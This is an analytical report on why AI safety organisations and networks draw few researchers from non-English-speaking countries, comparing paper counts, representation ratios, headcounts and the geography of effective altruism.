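# Why AI safety networks include few researchers from outside the English-speaking world

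## What needs explaining, and how can the explanations be tested?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field study whether a model behaves well on inputs that weren't in its training data, what happens inside it when it produces an answer, whether it could help someone make a weapon, and how governments should regulate the companies that build it. The AI safety network consists of the organisations, fellowships, funders, online forums and events whose participants identify with the field. Many researchers publish on the same problems without belonging to this network.

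The network's main hubs are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. AI research as a whole is spread much more widely, but the network includes few researchers from outside the English-speaking countries (the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The practical worry is that problems will be missed. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, an essay by a researcher who builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English, warns that AI systems may fail African users unnoticed if no African researchers are there to point out the failures.

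There is no settled view of what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a very broad definition, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Work on bias or privacy therefore counts, as does work on runaway AI. They also show that people in the field often talk as if only catastrophes from future systems counted. Frontier AI safety is the narrower area concerned with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Much of it deals with loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

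The number of AI safety papers a country appears to produce depends on how the field is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, defined it broadly as work on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal harmful side effects in real-world use. This includes work on explainability and biased data, but excludes purely moral arguments about what fairness is and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. A country with hundreds of engineers working on robustness and nobody working on loss of control will appear to have many safety researchers under this definition and none under a narrow one.

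### How the field grew

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its first aim was to build advanced AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, say it shifted its focus to the dangers of AI in 2005, but Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, consider the timing of that shift unclear. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It closed in 2024, and Sandberg (2024) recounts its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*.

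Members of the two institutes spent years arguing on mailing lists. Yudkowsky's essays then attracted readers on LessWrong, an English-language forum whose regulars, the "rationalists", treat clear thinking as a skill to practise. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced the ideas to a general audience in 2014.

Effective altruism came to AI safety by a different route. Its followers use evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good, and the movement's roots are largely in Oxford and the Bay Area. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit*, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre at Oxford in 2011, the year the movement got its name. The movement has no membership list. More than 60% of the grant money from organisations associated with it between 2012 and 2023 went to global health and development. The Centre says effective altruism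 is distinct from rationalism and from longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority.

Effective altruism has unusual influence within AI safety, though. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes effective altruists as a small part of global health and animal welfare work but the dominant part of AI safety, partly because they took up the problem so early. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also describes them as heavily influencing the field's direction. This influence has recently become a political issue. Senior figures in the Trump administration attacked the movement in September 2026, as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), and the accusations in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) include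 alarmism and cult-like behaviour.

Large donors arrived in the middle of the 2010s. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 as the landmark. That year Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the MIT professor Max Tegmark had helped to found. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the American foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, started a programme on AI risk. By 2023, Campos and Schiff report, it had made $330 million in grants to the field. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article on the field's insularity is fairly hard on the people it pays for.)

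All of these institutions were in the United States or Britain. That isn't a full explanation, because much of the AI industry was in the same places, and an early start in Oxford and Berkeley doesn't by itself keep researchers in Warsaw or Jakarta from joining later. An explanation also has to show how the early pattern lasted.

### Three meanings of "non-Anglophone"

A hypothetical researcher, Aigerim, grew up in a Russian-speaking family in Almaty, Kazakhstan, and now works for an AI safety non-profit in London. She would be counted as British by place of work, Kazakhstani by country of origin, and a Russian speaker by first language. She would therefore be an Anglophone researcher in the first count but not in the other two.

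Small changes to her life would change which meanings of "non-Anglophone" apply to her. If she takes a job back in Almaty, she becomes non-Anglophone by place of work too, though her training and accent are the same. If her parents had raised her in Toronto, her origin would be Anglophone but her first language would still be Russian.

Most counts of papers classify authors by where they work, because papers list authors' employers but not their birthplaces. Place of work is easily confused with nationality. ETO's *AI safety* credits a paper to a country when at least one author works for an organisation there, yet the notes to the same table refer to missing information about "author nationality". In that table, Aigerim's papers would be credited to Britain, and one she wrote with a colleague in Munich would be credited to both Britain and Germany, but none would be credited to Kazakhstan.

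Whether researchers are counted by where they work or where they come from also matters for the explanations. Emigration reduces the number of researchers working in a country but not the number who come from it. Aigerim, however, still has to put extra effort into writing in a second language after she moves to London.

### Six explanations

The most familiar proposed explanation is the geography of effective altruism. People mostly find AI safety through other people. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes an imaginary undergraduate at an American research university who joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence* there, discovers the forums and eventually chooses a career to match. Organisations then hire partly from among people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that choosing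 someone already known is "just so much easier". A field that recruits this way would tend to keep drawing people from the places where it started.

Philanthropic grants could also produce a similar geographic pattern. A small number of funders pay for many of the salaries, fellowships and offices. If they give mainly to people they know or can easily vet, jobs appear where those people live, and researchers elsewhere take up other work that has funding.

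Working in English creates further difficulties. Reading, writing and arguing take longer in a second language. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, a first-person account by a Russian-speaking former editor now living in the United States, describes readers who mistake an unfamiliar way of arguing for imprecise thought.

China needs a separate explanation because it has one of the world's largest AI research communities. Politics may keep its researchers at a distance through visa rules, controls on foreign money and organisations, caution about sensitive subjects, and American suspicion. If so, researchers in Beijing could work on the same problems as colleagues in Berkeley and still be outside the network.

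When industry attracts safety researchers, the result can be either of two different losses. AI companies have the computing power and the money. According to Transformer, the average American doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. A researcher in Seoul may leave safety for capability work, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful or useful, and then the whole safety field loses her. Or she may move to San Francisco and continue working on safety there, which is a loss for South Korea but not for the field.

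The last explanation is cultural. People in some countries may see less danger in new technology, or a different danger, so fewer of them choose this work. The cause may also lie in the field's own culture. Chinasa Okolo, moderating a webinar on global perspectives held by the American think tank Brookings (2025), said that accounts of AI safety often put Western perspectives first. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) records a related criticism, that the field's ties to effective altruism and rationalism made it ideologically uniform and shut out other voices. If these criticisms are right, a researcher in Nairobi may worry a good deal about AI but not recognise her worries in what the network calls safety.

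### Four comparisons

Nearly all the evidence is observational, since nobody can rerun the last 25 years with the founding institutes in Seoul. The six explanations therefore have to be tested by comparisons, and four comparisons can be made for most of them.

One test is to compare countries. Researchers in India and Singapore use English, although neither country is among the six English-speaking countries. If the difficulty of working in English is the main obstacle, India and Singapore should be better represented in AI safety networks than countries of similar research strength where people work in another language. The effect of language would be hard to isolate, though, because countries differ in many other ways. Singapore, for example, is also rich, small and well connected.

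Comparing safety with other AI research in the same country controls for many of those differences. The measure is the representation ratio, which is a country's share of AI safety papers divided by its share of all AI papers in the same database. A ratio below 1 means the country is under-represented in safety relative to its AI research overall.

Suppose that, without obstacles, a country would publish 1,000 AI papers a year, 50 of them on safety, while the rest of the world publishes 9,000, with 450 on safety. The country would have a tenth of each, so the ratio of its share of safety papers to its share of all AI papers would be 1. If the burden of writing in English halved its output to 500 papers, with 25 on safety, its share would fall to about 5.3% of all AI papers (500 out of 9,500) and of safety papers (25 out of 475). The ratio would still be 1 because the country would have lost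 half its research across the board, with no shortage specific to safety.

To get one, safety has to suffer more than the rest. With 10 safety papers instead of 25, the country's share of safety papers would be 10 out of 460, about 2.2%, and the ratio would drop to roughly 0.4. The algebra is short. Write *s* and *a* for the country's safety papers and all its AI papers, and *S* and *A* for the world's:

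representation ratio = (*s* / *S*) ÷ (*a* / *A*) = (*s* / *a*) ÷ (*S* / *A*)

A cause that reduces a country's safety research (*s*) and its AI research as a whole (*a*) by the same factor doesn't change *s* / *a*, the portion of the country's AI research that concerns safety. So anyone who blames English or industry salaries for a shortage specific to safety has to explain why they affect safety research more than other AI research. English may do so because much of the discussion in AI safety takes place in long forum essays, where style matters more than it does in a table of benchmark results, but that claim needs its own evidence.

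Comparing a country's published papers with its network membership can help show where people drop out. If a country produces many safety papers but few fellows, grantees or forum members, the obstacle probably lies at or near the point of joining the network. Joining can be difficult. The Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires "significant trust" from existing members, and Transformer notes that working on alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) for a living isn't enough. If papers are scarce too, the cause more likely arises earlier, in universities or in the choice of topic.

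Paper counts usually cover a broader range of safety work than the network does, so part of any gap between them may come from this difference in subject. The databases can also miss people. For example, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers only papers with English titles and abstracts, and leaves out work published only in Chinese.

Finally, explanations can be tested against changes over time. A funding programme that began in 2016 can't have caused a pattern that already existed in 2010, though it may have sustained it. Sudden changes are more informative than gradual ones. The FTX Future Fund, a large donor to AI safety and other effective altruist causes, dissolved in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Its grantees' research had nothing to do with the bankruptcy, so what happened to them afterwards is better evidence of the effect of funding than years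 of steady growth in both grants and researchers.

### Causes that run backwards, and causes that combine

Steady growth is hard to interpret because growth may attract grants as well as result from them. Suppose a group in Warsaw grows from five people to ten in a year, then receives a foundation grant and has twenty people a year later. The grant may have caused the second doubling, or the foundation may have noticed a group that would have doubled anyway.

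Funders in this field are familiar with the problem of judging what a grant changed. Campos and Schiff illustrate it with an imaginary researcher, Alice, whose grant is worth only the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If ten other teams were on the same track, that difference may be very small. The same question of what would have happened without the funding applies to a country. A map showing that grants and researchers cluster in the same cities can't answer it, so one would want to study groups that a funder nearly backed, or a fund that opened or closed for reasons unrelated to the researchers.

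The other explanations may also have cause and effect backwards. Companies may open safety teams where safety researchers already live. Public concern about AI may be low in a country because it has few safety researchers to raise the alarm.

The six causes can also affect one another. If effective altruists start the first organisations, advise the donors and staff the fellowships, the movement's geography influences the networks partly through grants. A statistical comparison that holds grants constant would then remove part of the movement's effect and understate its importance. In such a case, it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the blame.

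If a remedy fails, the barrier it targeted may still matter. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, written by a former editor, describes language, money, foreign credentials and missing contacts as interlocking barriers, so that removing one leaves a person blocked by the rest. That is one person's experience, but the logic holds more widely. If nobody in Almaty can afford six months without pay, translating an introductory course into Russian may not change the number of new researchers, even though language could still have been keeping people out.

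## How large is the shortage on each way of counting?

The Emerging Technology Observatory has the fullest count of AI safety papers by country. For 2019 to 2024, it credits the United States with 11,829 papers (21% of the world total) and China with 6,772 (12%). Germany follows with 2,588, Britain with 2,471 and India with 2,327. Canada, Australia, France, Italy and Japan complete the top ten.

Judging by these figures, the field doesn't look confined to the English-speaking world. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia together account for at most about 30% of the total, and that assumes no paper had authors in more than one country. Carnegie Mellon University has the most papers of any institution (646), but Tsinghua University in Beijing (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494) come next, ahead of MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The Technical University of Munich is also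 in the top ten, though no British institution is. The top ten companies include Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the German engineering firm Bosch.

Still, a country that does a lot of research should produce many safety papers. Whether China's 6,772 papers is a lot depends on how much AI research China does in total and on which papers ETO's method counts as safety research.

### How ETO finds a safety paper

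ETO trained a classifier to identify AI safety papers because the database held nearly two million AI papers, too many for people to read. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the database, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked whether each was relevant to AI safety. Other researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, most of them based on particular words in a title or abstract, and used them to train the model on a larger set.

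When ETO checked the classifier against human labels, its precision was 73.1% and its recall 79.8%. This means about 27 of every 100 papers it marks as safety aren't safety papers by ETO's definition, and it misses about 20 of every 100 that are. Those errors are large for a count, but they mostly cancel out in a comparison of countries' shares if the error rates are the same in every country. ETO gives error rates only for the whole set, so it's hard to know whether they are.

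The definition covers a broad range of topics but rather few kinds of writing. ETO leaves out research agendas, and papers on public policy are less likely to qualify. The database consists of journal articles, preprints and similar work, so it misses essays published only on forums. People in the AI safety network write a lot of agendas, policy papers and forum essays, so the count probably understates the work from countries where the network is strongest.

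The size of the shortage also depends on which topics count as safety, because countries specialise in different ones. ETO includes research on unwanted bias, which comes disproportionately from the United States. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of who publishes on bias in AI, counts 337 papers with a first author in the United States, 51 in China, 47 in Britain and 39 in Germany. First authors in China wrote 17.2% of the papers on bias in language models but only 1.3% of those on general fairness. The United States leads China by more than six to one in this literature, compared with less than two to one in ETO's safety data, so excluding bias from the definition of safety might make China look better represented. A research community with quite different roots from effective altruism can also be at least as concentrated in the United States.

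### Two representation ratios, step by step

Calculating a representation ratio also requires each country's share of all AI papers. ETO credits China with 459,932 AI papers (25% of the world total) and the United States with 261,681 (14%), using the same years and counting rules.

China's ratio is its 12% of safety papers divided by its 25% of all AI papers:

12 ÷ 25 = 0.48

The American calculation is the same:

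21 ÷ 14 = 1.5

China therefore has about half as many safety papers as its share of AI research would predict, and the United States has about one and a half times as many as its own share would. ETO's rounding of percentages has little effect on these ratios. The true Chinese ratio must lie between about 0.45 and 0.51, and the American one between about 1.4 and 1.6.

The other form of the formula shows the same pattern and doesn't require world totals. Safety papers make up 1.5% of China's AI research (6,772 of 459,932 papers) and 4.5% of America's (11,829 of 261,681). An AI paper from an American institution is about three times as likely to be about safety as one from a Chinese institution.

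Rounding matters more for smaller countries, since a "2%" could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, so the table below uses paper counts. ETO's figures for the United States and China imply roughly 56,000 safety papers and 1.84 million AI papers worldwide, or about 31 safety papers per 1,000 AI papers.

| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | All AI papers, 2019–2024 | Safety papers per 1,000 AI papers | Representation ratio | Growth in safety papers |
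|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 45 | 1.5 | 66% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 39 | 1.3 | 139% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 34 | 1.1 | 137% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 77,219 | 32 | 1.0 | 119% |
| France | 1,159 | 40,424 | 29 | 0.9 | 109% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 42,216 | 25 | 0.8 | 176% |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 16 | 0.5 | 130% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 15 | 0.5 | 365% |
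| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 12 | 0.4 | 1,481% |

South Korea isn't among the ten countries with the most AI safety papers, so it has fewer than 931, and its ratio can't be much above 0.6.

The low ratios in this table are all in Asia, and India has the lowest, although its researchers work in English. Germany's ratio is higher than Britain's and Canada's, and France's is close behind theirs, so the table doesn't divide English-speaking countries from the rest. Britain's ratio is surprisingly ordinary for a country with one of the network's two main hubs.

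The pattern changes somewhat among highly cited papers (the top 10% by citations each year). The United States has 30% of these in safety and 24% in AI as a whole, a ratio of 1.25. China's shares are 16% and 33%, so its ratio is still 0.48. Britain's ratio falls from 1.0 to about 0.7, and Germany's from 1.3 to about 1. Singapore and India both use English in research but are at opposite ends of the list. Singapore enters the top ten with 165 highly cited safety papers and a ratio of at least 1, while India's ratio is about 0.3.

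China's ratio seems to be low because safety work is a small part of its enormous research system, not because it lacks strong safety groups. Tsinghua has more highly cited safety papers than any other institution, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. Chinese safety papers average 35.5 citations each, compared with 22.3 for Chinese AI papers generally.

### Could the missing papers be in Chinese?

ETO limits its count to English-language articles partly out of necessity. It once had better coverage of Chinese journals, but its *Documentation* for the country tables explains that Chinese policies have made the data difficult to obtain. ETO asks readers to treat figures on China with particular care.

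Leaving out Chinese-language papers lowers China's totals, but the effect on the ratio is less clear, because those papers are missing from the counts of both all AI research and safety research. If 1.5% of them are about safety, as in the English-language sample, adding them would raise the ratio only slightly, because China's share of all AI papers would rise along with its share of safety papers. Even 500,000 extra papers, more than ETO has found for China so far, would raise the ratio only from 0.48 to about 0.54.

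To lift the ratio to 1, a large share of the missing papers would have to be about safety. Even if all of them were, China would need roughly 10,000 more safety papers, well over the number ETO has found so far. Chinese journals may well hold some safety research that foreigners don't see, and people who write on regulation or social effects have good reason to publish at home. But it seems very unlikely that there is enough to close the gap.

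ETO includes papers with no recorded country in the world total but can't credit them to any country. The ten leading countries' safety papers add up to at most 57% of the world total, compared with 70% for all AI papers. Either smaller countries do relatively more safety work, or safety papers more often lack information about employers. If the second explanation is right, every ratio in the table is a little too low. The comparison between China and the United States would still hold unless this information were missing much more often for one country than the other.

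Mixing databases would distort the comparison more. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts China's share of AI publications in 2025 at 36% and the US share at 12%. Dividing ETO's safety shares by those figures would give China a ratio of 0.33 and the United States 1.75, making the gap look much larger. But Hung's figures cover one recent year and split the credit for each paper among its authors' countries, while ETO's cover six years and give each country full credit.

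### Has the American share halved?

ETO has published its safety figures three times, and the American share has dropped with each update while China's has stayed at 12%. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the American share at 40% for 2017 to 2022. The next edition put it at 30% for 2018 to 2023, and the current figure is 21% for 2019 to 2024.

The paper counts behind these percentages suggest that American dominance did not collapse within a few years. Forty per cent of the first edition's 30,000 papers is about 12,000, and 30% of the second edition's 45,000, as ETO reported them, is about 13,500. The latest edition has 11,829 American papers. Each edition drops the oldest year and adds a new one, so the count should rise in a growing field. American safety research did grow over the period, yet nearly 1,700 American papers seem to have disappeared between the second edition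 and the latest.

Published research doesn't disappear, so the records must have changed. In August 2025 ETO updated its data sources and the software that matches the employers named on papers to known organisations. That update is the most likely cause, though ETO hasn't said how much it altered the American count. The drop from 40% to 30% is also suspicious. Between those editions the total rose by 15,000 papers but the American count rose by only about 1,500, which would mean that the United States suddenly contributed a tenth of the net increase.

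The direction of the change is more believable than its size. American safety papers grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, the slowest rate in the top ten, while China's grew by 365%, so the ratio of American to Chinese papers fell by nearly two thirds. The American share of AI research as a whole is falling too. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put it at 18% for 2017 to 2022, and it is now 14%. Hung reports a fall from 18.5% in 2020 to 12% in 2025.

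China's ratio was 0.48 (12 ÷ 25) in both the first and latest editions, while the American ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.5. China nonetheless seems to have been moving towards safety. Its safety papers grew 4.7-fold while its AI papers as a whole grew 2.2-fold, so safety's share of Chinese AI research roughly doubled. That share rose by about a quarter in the United States and about fivefold in India, where it started from almost nothing. A six-year average therefore probably overstates the current Asian shortage, though it is uncertain by how much, partly because ETO's figures for the latest two years are often incomplete.

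### Most conference papers on safety come from outside the network

ETO's category includes many people who would not describe themselves as working on AI safety. A 2026 tracker of the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS uses a narrower one. Its makers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers those conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 by title and abstract, separating safety from neighbouring subjects such as fairness, truthfulness and the reliability of ordinary systems. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

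On this definition, the conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of the total, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, with NeurIPS still to come. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences into similar categories. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 in that count, close to the tracker's 0.7% and 6.1%. Both counts rely on language models reading abstracts, so they could share some mistakes, but the trend doesn't depend on one team's instructions to the models.

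The tracker's search for links to the network is more useful here. Its makers listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then looked for those names in each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements. A language model checked whether each match was a real connection or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text they could obtain had one, or about 16%.

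The network's annual output at these conferences grew from five papers to 150, while the number of papers with no visible link to it grew from four to 804. The field once consisted largely of people who knew each other, but the network neither employs nor funds most of the people who now publish at these conferences.

The 16% is a minimum. The tracker's makers think they missed about a tenth of affiliations, and their search can miss an acknowledgement in an appendix. Conference papers also aren't the network's preferred form of publication. The collection contains nine papers on AI control (the study of how to get safe work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers) and 27 on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems). The network specialises in both, but people who work on them often publish reports and forum posts instead. The biggest category,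 with 657 papers, is interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), which universities everywhere work on.

The tracker shows that network membership is a poor guide to who does safety research, but it doesn't show where the researchers outside the network are. Its published results break papers down by year, conference, topic, organisation and funder, but not by the authors' countries, so the 804 unlinked papers could come mostly from Shanghai and Seoul or mostly from Stanford and Illinois. Each entry leads to the paper, so someone could find out by adding the authors' employers. That would be the best available test of whether the shortage in ETO's broad category also exists in narrower safety research.

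A wider range of authors also doesn't guarantee a wider range of concerns. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva identified, eight mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because the definitions put most work on discrimination in a separate ethics category. But it is still relevant to the worry that problems will be missed, because counting authors' addresses doesn't show whose problems they are working on.

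### A headcount made from inside the network

Another way to measure the field is to count the people safety organisations employ. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, estimates that about 600 people work on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one. The estimate for 2022 was 400 for both groups combined.

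The geography of this list is very different from ETO's. Roughly half of the 1,100 posts are at organisations with headquarters in the United States, and a quarter are at organisations with headquarters in Britain. This split is rough because several groups work mostly online and companies such as Google DeepMind have staff in both countries. Even so, the government's AI Security Institute (75 across the two lists), Google DeepMind (40), the Centre for the Governance of AI (40) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25) alone make up 16% of the world total, while Britain has 4% of the safety papers in ETO's data.

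China has five entries: Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the China AI Safety and Development Association, the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI. Together they have 45 posts, about 4% of the total. Continental Europe's biggest entry is the European AI Office, a regulator, with 50 posts. No organisation from India, Japan or South Korea is on either list.

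Many of the most productive institutions in ETO's ranking are also missing from the list. Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Technical University of Munich published more than 1,400 safety papers between them, counting any joint papers more than once, but none has its own entry. Georgia Tech and Microsoft, which are also in ETO's top ten, don't have entries either, so American research groups are left out too if they don't call themselves safety organisations.

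How the author built the list explains much of this. He found organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and drew on data from MATS, a training programme at the centre of the network. He then estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and describes the final figures as intuitive guesses. A laboratory with a Chinese website, no staff on LinkedIn and no contacts at MATS would be very easy to miss.

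A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley wrote that the technical list left out many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety, and gave a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment" as an example. He also objected that the post measured how many people work at AI safety organisations rather than how many work on AI safety. The author agreed.

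The same commenter said his own centre had about 18 technical staff, while the list gave it 10, even though it is one of the oldest institutions in the field and a few minutes from other organisations on the list. Under the LessWrong version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the technical list. A third noticed that estimates for past years had kept rising and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%. The author attributed part of the rise to a change in his model, in which every organisation now has its present size from the year it was founded.

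Some entries are too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 posts concerned the risks of very advanced AI. Counting only those would lower the British figure by about 19, which would barely change it.

Errors of this size matter far more for China because its starting number is so small. If the list missed 100 people at Chinese laboratories and nobody elsewhere, China's true share of the headcount is about 12%, the same as its share of ETO's safety papers. If it missed 300, the share is about 25%, the same as China's share of all AI research. A hundred people is only a handful of university groups, and readers could immediately name a missing laboratory, so the gap between China's 12% of papers and 4% of the headcount may largely reflect who did the counting.

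### Papers, membership or visibility?

The shortage therefore varies by country. China publishes about half the safety research that its size in AI would predict, and missing Chinese-language papers or rounding probably don't account for the whole gap. It is less certain that China's absence from the network's lists reflects a shortage, because the people who compile them see so little of China. India and Japan resemble China in the paper count, and South Korea probably does too. No commenter named a missing group in any of these three countries, but commenters who know the field through the same forums as the compilers might not have heard of one either.

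Germany does slightly less AI research than Britain and published slightly more safety papers. Yet Britain has about a quarter of the posts in the headcount, while no German university or public agency is on either list. English-speaking compilers can easily find and read German websites, which are often in English, so poor visibility explains the gap less well than it does for China. German researchers evidently work on subjects that ETO counts as safety without joining or founding organisations that the network recognises.

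Part of that contrast may come from what the papers study. If most German safety papers are about robustness, such as whether a car's vision system can cope with snow, Germany could have a shortage of frontier safety researchers that the broad count doesn't show. ETO's public tables don't separate frontier safety from other safety research.

All of these counts are based on where people work. The headcount can show that most of the jobs are in Britain and the United States, but the people who hold them may come from a considerably wider range of countries.

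## Did the geography of effective altruism set the pattern?

In the headcount of safety organisations, about three quarters of posts are at organisations headquartered in the United States or Britain, where effective altruism began. The simplest explanation is that the movement supplied the staff.

If the geography of effective altruism set the pattern, a large share of safety researchers should have entered the field through effective altruism, and its members should live in roughly the same places as the safety jobs. A country with many effective altruists should also do more safety research than the size of its AI field predicts, even if few people there speak English at home.

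### From a student group to a salary

Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, came across these ideas at 14 through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky published online. It led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group, but he still expected to go into finance. Then he had a call with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation in the movement, which introduced him to people who worked on AI safety for a living. He did three internships in a year, and the AI company Anthropic offered him a job. His account appears in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a staff member at Coefficient Giving whose team funds many of the groups and programmes involved.

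Anyone who reads English can start on this path, because the novel and the forum are free online. Location matters more later. Nanda could join the Cambridge group because he was studying at Cambridge. He did one internship remotely, for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and says it was "a bit of a mess", partly because of the eight-hour time difference.

Ryan Kidd helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland while doing a doctorate in physics, but he needed to go to California to meet funders and future colleagues. He met them through a workshop in Berkeley in 2022, and he now directs the MATS training programme.

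Hiring can then keep jobs within the same circle. Transformer gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. It began as a project of another safety organisation and has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, a funder with ties to the movement. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, listed reasons safety researchers gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

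*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* also identifies AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as ways the community spread its ideas. None of these requires living near a hub, so some of the movement's methods favoured Oxford and Berkeley less than others did.

### How many people came in this way?

A funder picked out Nanda and Kidd as success stories, so they show that the route exists but not how common it is. Two surveys by the same funder give a better idea of that. In autumn 2020 Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, surveyed 217 people about what had most increased the good they expected to do. Most worked on or were interested in the long-term future. On average, they had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20.

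Respondents gave university groups 65% to 75% of the credit they gave to all effective altruism groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, all in Britain or the United States, received 40% to 55%. But groups and discussion platforms together received only 10% to 20% of the credit for everything on Rose's list, so those four groups received about a tenth of the total at most. Organisations, a category that includes 80,000 Hours, received 60% to 70% of the total.

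In 2023 the funder asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. They had no list to choose from. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named an effective altruism conference and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing.

These percentages can't be added up to give the share of people who entered through effective altruism, because one person could name several items and some university groups focus on AI safety instead. The items most plainly part of the movement, leaving out university groups, are 80,000 Hours, the conferences, the Effective Altruism Forum, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the writings of MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Peter Singer. These items received 164 mentions in total, so between 20% and 50% of respondents named at least one. Including every university group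 would raise the upper limit to 75%.

Even the lower limit may be too high for the field as a whole. Rose invited mostly people whom the funder or its advisers knew, and the 2023 team found respondents partly through organisations that recruit for the field. Someone in Munich who came to AI safety through a doctorate in robotics would probably not have received the questionnaire.

Surveying more widely reached different people. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers, distributed a survey as widely as it could. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a former staff member estimated from the timing of the answers that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. This is a rough guess about people interested in the field, many of whom may never have worked in it. Still, anyone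 who understands English can watch a video as easily in Jakarta as in Oxford.

The 2023 answers also mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, but according to the Coefficient Giving essay, people now more often discover AI safety directly rather than through effective altruism. If the movement's geography was the main cause of the concentration, the concentration should weaken as fewer people enter through the movement. The headcount doesn't break down earlier years by country, so it can't show whether this has happened.

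### The movement is more spread out than the jobs

Of the effective altruists who answered the 2024 EA Survey, 34.4% lived in the United States and 13.5% in Britain. Another 32% lived elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world, though Canada (4.8%) and Australia (3.9%) made up nearly half of that last group. About 7% of respondents lived in low- and middle-income countries, half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

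The United States and Britain have about 48% of the movement but 75% of the posts. Chinese organisations have another 4% of the posts, which leaves only about a fifth for all other countries, including Canada and Australia. Continental Europe must therefore have a much smaller share of the posts than of the movement. China has a larger share of the posts than of the movement, since Brazil, India, China and the Philippines together make up only about 3.5% of the movement.

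Perhaps only committed members matter, since a casual reader of the forum is unlikely to change career. In Britain, 41% of respondents placed themselves in the top category of engagement, compared with 28% in the rest of Europe, 25% in the rest of the world and 24% in the United States. Counting only these people raises Britain's share of the movement to about 20%, close to its quarter of the posts. The American share falls to about 30%, even further below America's half of the posts.

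On these figures, the movement's geography explains Britain's share of the jobs fairly well but America's rather badly. The British match may partly reflect the jobs' effect on engagement, since people who get a job in AI safety may become more engaged in the movement. In Oxford, where the movement has many of its institutions, 72% of respondents were in the top engagement category.

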